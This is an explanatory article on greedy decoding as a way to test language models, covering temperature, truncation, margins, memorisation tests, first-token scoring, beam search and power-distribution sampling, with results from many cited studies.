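# Greedy decoding as a test of language models: what the most likely next token shows and what it misses

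## How a language model chooses its words, and what greedy decoding does

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a rule then uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding is the rule that always chooses the most probable piece. The main alternative is to choose at random, with more probable pieces chosen more often. Researchers have long relied on greedy decoding to test language models, and many published test scores describe only the text it produces.

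### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A model's vocabulary typically holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The network uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The decoding rule then picks a token, and the program appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the rule picks a special end marker or the response reaches a length limit.

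The next-token distributions also fix the probability of any whole response. Write x for the prompt and y for a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. By the chain rule of probability,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

If a model gives "Cats" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, "are" a probability of 0.5 after "Cats", and "playful" a probability of 0.1 after "Cats are", then a response has a 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02 chance of opening with those three tokens. The probabilities of all possible complete responses to a prompt make up the output distribution. This distribution is too large to write out in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens. The model instead computes next-token probabilities one step at a time, and the decoding rule determines which steps the program computes.

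Sampling draws each token at random according to the next-token distribution. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one per token, with each segment's length proportional to its token's probability. The dart lands most often in the longest segment, but it often lands elsewhere. Greedy decoding always takes the longest segment. Sampling every token with the probabilities left as the model computed them gives an exact random draw from the output distribution, so a large enough set of samples shows how often the model produces each kind of response.

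### Temperature, and greedy decoding as its limit

Most systems let the user adjust the next-token distribution before the draw. The usual control is the temperature, T, which enters the softmax as a divisor of the scores. If zᵥ is the score of token v, then

p(v) = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's own probabilities alone. At any other temperature it has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution and temperatures above 1 flatten it.

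Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, each city name is a single token, and the model assigns probability to only three of them.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| T → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row comes from squaring the probabilities in the first (0.25, 0.09 and 0.04) and dividing by the total, 0.38. At T = 1, "Canberra" is 1.67 times as likely as "Sydney". At temperature T the ratio is 1.67 to the power 1/T, which is 2.8 at T = 0.5 and 165 at T = 0.1. It grows without bound as T falls towards zero, while the order of the tokens stays the same. In the limit, all the probability is on the token that was ahead at the start, however small its lead, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so in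 practice "temperature zero" means taking the top-ranked token directly.

Adjusting the temperature still leaves every token some chance of being chosen, including thousands that make no sense in context. Aboulalaâ supposes that these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A sampled response of 500 tokens would then almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the response would build on that mistake. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, such as 0.9. This set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when it is spread over many.

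Greedy decoding is older than chatbots. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, trace the underlying problem to early speech recognition and machine translation, where the aim was to find the single most probable output for a given input. Checking every candidate was infeasible. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, was the shortcut that needed the least computation, but the response it finds may not be the most probable one overall. One good output is enough for a system that translates a sentence, but a researcher describing a model's behaviour may need more than that.

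### Base models and models with further training

The meaning of a high probability depends on how developers trained the model. They train a base model only to predict text, adjusting the network so that it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a very large collection of documents. Its next-token distribution is therefore an estimate of how text of this kind usually continues. In Aboulalaâ's account, a high probability in that sense marks a passage as typical, not as correct. Given an exam question, a base model may well continue with a second exam question, because one question often follows another in exam papers.

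Chat products run on models that have had further training. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on requests paired with suitable responses. They often follow this with training on human preferences. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the training raises the probability of responses that this second model scores highly. Reasoning models, of which Xiao and Zhu name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as early examples, write out a long chain of thought before the answer. After any of this training, the probability of a continuation is still the chance that the model will write it when sampled at T = 1, which is what matters for testing, but it no longer estimates how often the continuation occurs in human documents.

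When a model writes a chain of thought, greedy decoding also chooses the tokens that lead up to the answer. In the example of the capital cities, it chose the answer in one step. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it names a city, and greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token each time. The first token it picks may only begin a sentence such as "Let me think about this", and the probabilities for the final answer depend on all the reasoning before it.

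### From a response to a score

An evaluation is a set of questions or tasks with a procedure for scoring what the model writes. A program puts each question into a prompt, collects a response up to some maximum length, finds the answer in it and marks the answer right or wrong. When no program can check the answer, a second language model often grades the response against written criteria. The score is usually the share of questions the model got right.

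Decoding is only one step in producing a score, and other steps can change the score a lot. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics. With a limit of 8 tokens per response, the model scored 0.08%, because the program cut off every response before the working was finished. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. In another experiment, Verma applied three rules for finding the answer in the text to the same set of responses. Taking the last number in the response gave a score of 90.37%, while the least successful rule gave 54.59%. A greedy score therefore depends partly on the length limit and the answer-finding rule, and two greedy scores for the same model can differ for reasons unrelated to its probabilities.

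### Ranking, propensity and capability

The same response can serve as evidence for quite different claims, and much of the argument over greedy decoding comes from running them together.

One greedy step shows which continuation the model ranks first, which in the example is "Canberra", but not how probable the model makes it. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 would produce the same greedy answer as the model in the table, which gave it 0.5.

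An evaluator may instead want to know the model's propensity to do something, meaning how often it does it under stated conditions. At T = 1, the model in the table names Sydney in 30% of its answers, and a company planning to release it to the public has reason to care about that figure. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensity" for systematic tendencies such as bias, flattery or aversion to risk, and they point out that a tendency can make a model fail a task it is able to do. They imagine a system that likes red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, a system with the same ability to compare sums can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

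Capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully on a given occasion. A correct answer is evidence of competence unless it was a lucky guess, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that competence is absent, because the prompt may have been unclear or the length limit too short. Evaluators therefore try different prompts and settings before concluding that a model cannot do something, a practice called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that an evaluation without elicitation can badly misjudge what a model can do.

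The scoring has to match the claim. With several responses to each question, an evaluator can report the average share that are correct, whether the answer most of them agree on is correct, or whether at least one is correct. According to the network's guide, this choice changes what the evaluation measures. With a single greedy response per question, all three scores are the same, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone which claim it supports.

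### Why evaluators took up greedy decoding

Cost is the plainest reason for using greedy decoding. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, observe that most evaluations use one response per question because running and grading a large model is expensive. To measure sampling on GSM8K, they drew 128 responses to each question, or 168,832 for each model, while greedy decoding needed 1,319. A smaller study, *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), tested three models on 240 questions each, with one greedy run and four runs at each of three temperatures. Greedy decoding accounted for 720 of the 9,360 responses. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, include time and cost among the reasons few benchmark studies measure how much their scores vary.

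Greedy decoding also needs no random numbers. Sampling uses a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed, and a different seed gives different text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) demonstrates this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model. Their sampled outputs match only because the program has put their random number generators in the same state, while their greedy outputs match without that step. Evaluators value this because it removes one explanation for a difference between two scores, but the benefit can be modest. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) used greedy decoding for its main experiments partly to avoid variation between seeds. In a check with five seeds at each temperature, the standard deviation of the overall score was less than 1.5 percentage points, because averaging over many questions had already smoothed out most of the random variation.

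Greedy decoding makes no random draws, but in practice repeating a test at temperature zero does not always produce the same text. People still commonly expect it to. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested 31 models with greedy decoding and gave reproducibility as the reason. Even if the text were identical every time, the score would still be uncertain, because the questions are a sample of all those that could have been asked. For a model that answers 90% of 1,319 questions correctly, the standard error from this sampling alone is about 0.8 percentage points.

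Finally, greedy decoding lets evaluators test every model with the same setting. Sampling requires choosing a temperature and perhaps k or p, and a value that suits one model may handicap another. Greedy decoding always takes the top-ranked token, so it leaves nothing to tune. Song and colleagues report that evaluators prefer it for mathematics and programming because they want a fair comparison, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, cite its use in Google's report on its Gemini models. Identical settings allow a fair comparison of greedy answers, but it is less clear that they allow a fair comparison of what the models can do, since greedy decoding may hurt one model more than another.

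Evaluators can no longer request greedy decoding from every model, because some offer no temperature control. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how long a list of identical items a model can count. Nine of the ten models chosen for repeat measurements offered no temperature control. Dai and Fan ran each of the ten five times and reported the spread.

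## What the top-ranked continuation shows about a model

At each step, a greedy run shows which token the model ranked first, given the prompt and the tokens already chosen. A 200-token response shows 200 of these top-ranked tokens, all on a single path. It does not show how probable they were, which tokens came second, or what the model would have ranked first after a different opening.

Greedy output doesn't show the margin, which is the gap in probability between the first-ranked and second-ranked tokens. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 at one step, and at another gives its top token 0.34 and two other tokens 0.33 each. Both steps look the same in the output, but sampling at T = 1 would pick the top token 99 times in 100 at the first step and only about one time in three at the second. The difference compounds over a whole response. If every token in a 50-token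 response had a probability of 0.99, sampling would reproduce the greedy path about 60% of the time. At 0.34 per token, it would almost never do so.

Near-ties also occur between whole continuations. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in its training data. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the greedy continuation had a probability of 0.1477 and the book's exact wording had a probability of 0.1431. The model therefore fails a greedy test of whether it reproduces the passage, although sampling would produce the exact wording about one time in seven.

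### Recovering the margin from log-probabilities

Some systems report the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of each token and of its highest-ranked alternatives. In the example above, the 0.99 token has a log-probability of about −0.01. The 0.34 token has −1.08 and its closest alternatives have −1.11, which shows the near-tie. The log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response add up to the log-probability of the whole response. An evaluator with access to the model can also calculate this total for a text the model did not write, in a single pass and without sampling. Cooper and colleagues recommend this method for measuring how likely a model is to reproduce an exact passage.

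Only some systems report token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could obtain the 20 most probable tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but no log-probabilities from Gemini Flash 2.0 or Claude 3.5. Systems that do report probabilities usually give them only for the top few tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reads answers from the top five tokens and flags any case where the valid answers among them have a combined probability below 0.90.

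A wide margin shows that the model will nearly always make the same choice, but not that the choice is better. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined the opening tokens of answers to GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B, a Google model, gave its first-ranked opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 3 in 10 million. Forcing the model to begin with lower-ranked tokens hardly changed its share of correct answers. In the base model, the probabilities were more even, but lower-ranked tokens did lead to fewer correct answers. The much wider margin after instruction tuning therefore did not reflect a similar gap in answer quality.

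### Why temperature and top-k do not change the greedy path

Temperature divides every token's score by the same positive number. This can widen the top token's lead in probability from 0.01 to 0.9, or shrink it from 0.9 to 0.01, but it doesn't change the order of the tokens.

Truncation also leaves the top token in place. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes top-k, top-p and similar methods as cutoffs in the ranked list of tokens. The top token is always kept, and rescaling multiplies the probabilities of all the kept tokens by the same factor. The greedy path is therefore the same whatever temperature, k or p the evaluator sets. Settings that alter the scores of particular tokens can change the path. A repetition penalty, for example, lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which can move another token into first place.

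Greedy decoding does not depend on sampling settings such as temperature, so it is a useful check on results from sampling. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models to write out how likely a described traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. Most of their experiments used a temperature of 0.2. The answers differed greatly between models and between sizes of Llama. The findings held when they repeated the experiments with greedy decoding, so random draws cannot explain the disagreement. A company cannot use a greedy run to learn how its product's behaviour would change if it raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1, because temperature does not affect greedy decoding.

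### Long matches with training text

Some conclusions about a model require knowing only which tokens it ranks first. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, the standard test for memorisation. The evaluator takes a passage from the training data, prompts the model with the first part, decodes greedily and checks whether the output matches the rest exactly. Both parts are usually 50 tokens long, so a match means that the next token of the original text ranked first 50 times in a row. Even a model whose top token matched the original 90% of the time, independently at each step, would reproduce all 50 tokens only 0.5% of the time.

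Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation, since a capable model can guess a stock phrase or the end of a date. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. With 10-token continuations, the model greedily reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the unseen passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%. Predictability alone would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, or 37 of them. It also reproduced one passage from the later entries, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

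A model told to repeat a passage in its prompt will usually do so, even if it has never seen the passage before. The same researchers confirmed that the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B repeated training and unseen passages at equal rates. A long greedy match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation only when the prompt does not reveal the text. Greedy decoding also misses much memorised text, as the *Gatsby* example suggests, so the lack of a match is weak evidence against memorisation.

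### Testing whether a token still permits a good answer

A greedy continuation can also test whether a single token is acceptable, and the test takes little compute. Banayeeanzade and colleagues wanted to know how far down the ranking acceptable next tokens lie. They took a partly written response, forced the model to add a particular token and let it finish greedily. A second model graded the result for grammar, sense and overall quality. If the grades were high enough, they counted the token as valid.

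In one story that began with "In", the token ranked 508th was a Chinese word, and the finished story scored 5 out of 10. The token ranked 10,002nd led to a story set in "Eco-Station 42", which scored 10. Acceptable tokens were mixed with unacceptable ones far down the list, so the top-ranked token is a poor guide to whether the others would have worked.

If the grader is right, one good completion is enough to show that the token permits a good answer, but a bad completion doesn't show that every other continuation would also have been bad. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers replaced each greedy continuation with ten sampled ones. For every possible cutoff in the ranking, they recalculated what share of the kept tokens were valid and how many of the valid tokens were kept. The curves were nearly unchanged.

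That supports greedy continuation as a proxy for this kind of overall measurement, though labels for individual tokens could have changed in both directions and cancelled out. The grader may be a bigger source of error, since it agreed with human labels on only 81% of a sample of 100 texts. Greedy decoding also requires far fewer continuations than sampling. One experiment tried 100 tokens at each of three successive steps, which makes a million branches, and ten samples for each would have required ten million continuations instead of one million.

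### Reasoning behind filler tokens

The second-ranked tokens are sometimes more informative than the greedy text. Earlier research showed that models can learn to solve reasoning problems while writing filler, such as rows of dots, in place of a chain of thought. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this in a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle. The model received seven groups of three digits and had to decide whether any three groups added up to zero, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The training data mixed examples that used filler with examples that spelled out the working.

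Greedy decoding produced filler and then an answer, but at the filler steps the second-ranked token was often a number from the intermediate steps missing from the output. Bharadwaj changed the decoding rule to choose the highest-ranked token that was not filler. The output then included the intermediate steps, and the answers were as accurate as before. Replacing the filler with random tokens worked much less well.

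Bharadwaj concludes that the model computes the steps internally and then replaces them with filler. Numbers dominated the network's early layers and filler took over only near the output, which supports this conclusion. But the model had also learned from examples with written working, and the modified rule fed each recovered number back in as input for the next step. The rule may therefore have switched the model to writing out its reasoning, rather than revealing what it had computed behind the filler. The experiment also covers only one artificial task and one model of 34 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It does show that a greedy response can look empty while the tokens ranked just below the top choices contain information about the problem.

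### First-token answers and written answers

Evaluators often score multiple-choice tests with a method that needs less computation than greedy decoding. They compute the next-token distribution once, at the start of the response, and take the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer. This letter can differ from the first token that greedy decoding would choose, because the comparison ignores all other tokens. A model that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "C" a probability of 0.04 may still receive credit for answering C.

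Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this method with what six instruction-tuned models wrote under greedy decoding. They used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each response. The table gives results for four of the models on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model | Questions where the answers differ | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first-token answer |
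|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring understated the accuracy of all these models, and the gap was largest for the smaller Llama models. The two methods can also produce similar accuracies from different answers. For Llama 2 70B, the accuracies are less than two points apart, but the answers differ on more than one question in eight.

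On a set of 414 questions about public issues, the mismatch between Llama 2 7B's first-token choices and its written answers reached 66.2%. Refusals explain much of this, because a model that declines to give an opinion in writing still assigns some probability to each letter. A sample answer of "C" in the prompt also swayed the first-token method, which recorded C for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers, while the written answers were spread more evenly. A companion study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when researchers altered the questions, except where the two agreed.

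The top-ranked token can look like an answer letter when it isn't the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is just the word "A". The paper also reports that Llama 3.1 8B ranked an answer letter first on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, though its accuracy was 63.1% under the usual method, which compares only the answer letters. When the response was started for the model with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", a letter ranked first on 99.3% of questions and accuracy rose to 68.4%. The change helped less with Microsoft's Phi-4, which went from ranking a letter first on 10.7% of questions to 41.2%.

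The first token is also harder to interpret when a model uses a chain of thought, because it comes before the reasoning that leads to the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measures confidence from first-token probabilities, and notes that this does not capture the probability of the answer a model gives after reasoning. Researchers also use that later confidence to choose among reasoning paths.

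*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) still uses first-token scoring to simulate survey answers from different countries, rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters so that they add up to 1. This rescaling discards the probability given to all other tokens, which could show that the model was about to write something other than an answer letter.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. The scoring method still produced a forecast by rescaling those five probabilities. The greedy continuation showed that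 the model was answering the quoted question first, since it wrote "A" and only then "50".

Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts scored 0.49 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Starting the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised this to 0.62, but the forecasts' squared error was still slightly worse than that of always guessing 50%. Guo and colleagues advise evaluators to add up the probabilities of the permitted answers, check which token ranks first in the whole vocabulary, and read the greedy continuation before trusting the score.

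## Why the best next token need not begin the most probable response

Greedy decoding often doesn't produce the most probable whole response, or mode. The mode may begin with a token that the model ranks second or lower, and greedy decoding never goes back to a token it has passed over.

### A two-token example

Suppose a model's vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The model then assigns probabilities to only four possible responses: aa, ab, ba and bb.

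| Response | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The probability that a response starts with a is 0 + 0.44 = 0.44, and the probability that it starts with b is 0.29 + 0.27 = 0.56, so greedy decoding picks b first. After b, the next token is a with probability 0.29 / 0.56 = 0.52, so greedy decoding picks a and produces ba. This response has probability 0.29, but the most probable response is ab, with probability 0.44.

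This happens because a token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that continue from it. Two fairly probable responses start with b, and their combined probability is higher than that of the single response that starts with a, although each is less probable on its own. Greedy decoding therefore picks b, but it can then write only one of the two. In a real model, a vague opening with millions of very improbable continuations may still be more probable than an opening with one highly probable continuation.

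When one response has more than half the total probability, each of its tokens has a probability above one half at its step, so greedy decoding finds it. Long responses rarely meet this condition, because even small uncertainties compound over many tokens.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to real use. A model has to add 2 and 2, and either guesses (probability 0.6) or plans a calculation first (0.4). It then answers 4 with probability 0.55 after a guess and 0.95 after a plan. Greedy decoding picks the guess followed by 4, which has a probability of 0.33, but the most probable response is the plan followed by 4, at 0.38. Both responses are correct, so greedy decoding can miss the most probable response without lowering its score.

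### Beam search and the exact mode

Beam search reduces the risk of discarding a good opening by keeping several partial responses at once. At each step, the program extends each partial response with every possible next token and keeps the B results with the highest total probability. At the end, it returns the most probable response it still holds. With B = 1, this is greedy decoding. With B = 2, the program in the example keeps both a and b after the first step, compares ab, ba and bb at the second, and returns ab.

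The computation grows roughly in proportion to B, and the search can still miss the mode. Suppose there are three possible openings. Two have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.34, and each splits evenly between two continuations, so the resulting responses have probabilities of 0.18 or 0.17. The third opening has a probability of 0.30 and only one continuation, which makes that response the mode. A beam of two drops this opening after the first step.

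Looking further ahead before each choice can even make the result worse. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) proves this with a family of examples. In a short version with rounded numbers, the possible responses are ccc (0.41), cdd (0.10), ddc (0.24) and ddd (0.25). Greedy decoding starts with c, which has a total probability of 0.51, and reaches the most probable response, ccc. A rule that compares pairs of tokens starts with d, because dd has a total of 0.49 and cc only 0.41, and ends at ddd.

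To be certain of finding the most probable response, a program must rule out every alternative. It does not have to check each one in full, because adding tokens can never raise a response's probability. Once it has found a complete response with a probability of 0.44, it can discard every opening whose probability is below 0.44. This saves a lot of work when a few responses have most of the probability, but very little when the probability is spread across many responses.

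Trauger and Tewari show that, in the worst case, no method that only queries a model's next-token probabilities can avoid the problem. Their proof uses a model that gives every token the same probability at every step. Any probability the method has not checked might be slightly higher than the rest, which would make a different response the most probable. The method therefore has to check about as many probabilities as there are possible responses, and this number grows exponentially with length. The proof does not show that a typical prompt is this hard, since real models usually favour some tokens strongly. Even so, an evaluator can rarely be sure that a long response is the most probable one, and the most probable response may be poor text.

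### Low temperature and the power distribution

Another approach is to favour probable whole responses when sampling. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this with the power distribution, in which the probability of each complete response is raised to a power α greater than 1 and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With α = 2, a response that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable.

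Sampling at a temperature of 1/α looks like the same operation, since it also raises probabilities to the power α. Karan and Du call this a common misconception. Temperature acts on one next-token distribution at a time, and each of those probabilities is already a sum over all later text. Write p(v, r) for the probability of a response that starts with token v and continues with r. The two methods give the first token v these weights, before rescaling:

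low temperature: (Σᵣ p(v, r))^α

power distribution: Σᵣ p(v, r)^α

The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that begin with it. Low temperature raises this sum to a power, while the power distribution raises each response's probability to that power before summing. The same difference arises at every later step except the last, where there are no continuations left to sum over.

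In the example with α = 2, low temperature gives token a the weight 0.44² = 0.194 and token b the weight 0.56² = 0.314, so the first token is a with probability 0.38. The power distribution gives token a the same weight but token b only 0.29² + 0.27² = 0.157, so the first token is a with probability 0.55. The table shows the probabilities of whole responses as α rises.

| α | ab, low temperature | ba, low temperature | ab, power distribution | ba, power distribution |
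|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| α → ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature concentrates samples on the greedy path, while raising α in the power distribution concentrates them on the mode, which is the most probable response. In this case, lowering the temperature makes that response steadily rarer.

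Ji and colleagues express the difference as a correction to each token's low-temperature weight. To calculate the correction, they raise the probability of each possible continuation of the token to the power α and add the results. The correction is 1 for a, which has only one possible continuation, and 0.50 for b, whose continuations are almost equally likely. Multiplying b's weight of 0.314 by 0.50 gives 0.157, as before. In their arithmetic example with α = 4, the model gives the answer 4 in 71% of ordinary samples, 74% of low-temperature samples and 86% of samples from the power distribution.

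Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling and sampling from the power distribution can produce almost entirely different responses, even when responses are only two tokens long. Their construction works, for example, when one opening has a probability of 1/11 and a single continuation, and the other has a probability of 10/11 spread evenly over 10,000 continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling produces the single-continuation opening about 1% of the time, and the power distribution produces it about 99% of the time. Greedy decoding takes the other opening and produces a response a thousand times less probable than the most probable one.

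### Karan and Du's sampler

Drawing exact samples from the power distribution requires adding up the powered probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that repeatedly proposes a change to a sample and decides at random whether to accept it. The algorithm uses only the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so the total cancels out. For reasoning tasks they set α = 4, and the procedure runs as follows.

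1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far. The model keeps everything before that position and rewrites the rest, again at temperature 0.25.
3. The program computes the probabilities of the old and new texts and accepts the new one with probability min{1, [p(new)^α / p(old)^α] × [q(old) / q(new)]}, where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that text. If it rejects the new text, it keeps the old one.
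4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the program repeats the process on the longer text. It continues until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The q terms correct for low-temperature rewriting producing some texts more often than others. Suppose that in the two-token example, with α = 2 and rewriting at temperature 0.5, the current text is ba and the model rewrites it from the start as ab. The formula gives (0.194 / 0.084) × (0.331 / 0.382) = 2.0, so the program always accepts the change. It accepts the reverse change half the time. Over many attempts, these decisions bring the frequencies of ab and ba to those of the power distribution. With only ten attempts per block, a long response may still be far from an exact sample.

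The repeated rewriting requires generating many more tokens than ordinary sampling does. Karan and Du estimate 8.84 times as many for a 679-token response, the average length on their mathematics test. The multiple grows in proportion to length, so the same formula gives about 130 times as many for a 10,000-token response.

### Results against the base model and reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared their sampler with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and a version of each model trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and successful responses become more probable. The training used a standard algorithm called GRPO on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The tests were MATH500 (500 problems from the same collection), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science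 questions). They scored one response per question from each method.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
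| | Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling beat both ordinary and low-temperature sampling in every case. Low temperature alone accounts for much of the gain over ordinary sampling, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The table has no greedy scores, so it does not directly show how much scores would rise if power sampling replaced greedy decoding.

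For the two Qwen models, reinforcement learning scored 3 to 4 points higher than power sampling on MATH500 and 4 to 6 points lower on HumanEval. For Phi, power sampling led by almost 60 points on HumanEval, but this is a poor comparison because the trained model scored lower than the model it started from, so the training had evidently damaged its programming ability. The GPQA results are too close to separate the methods, since a score based on 198 questions has a standard error of more than 3 points.

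Karan and Du conclude that base models can reason better in a single attempt than the usual sampling methods reveal. Whether reinforcement learning adds anything beyond this is a separate dispute. Their finding implies that a low score under greedy decoding can understate how well the same model would do if a program used its probabilities to compare longer stretches of text.

### What later samplers changed

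Much of the work in 2026 tried to reduce the computation that power sampling requires. Ji and colleagues dropped the repeated rewriting and estimated the correction for future text directly. They take the eight top-ranked candidates, sample eight continuations of each, and use the continuations' probabilities to adjust the candidates' weights. They report 75.8% accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 at 0.22 minutes per question, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's sampler.

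But when Zhou and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and timed it on the same model and test, it was the slowest of the power samplers, taking nearly twice as long as the others. The speed-up therefore seems to depend heavily on the implementation. All the power samplers they timed were about ten times slower than ordinary sampling. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the faster approximations still need substantially more computation.

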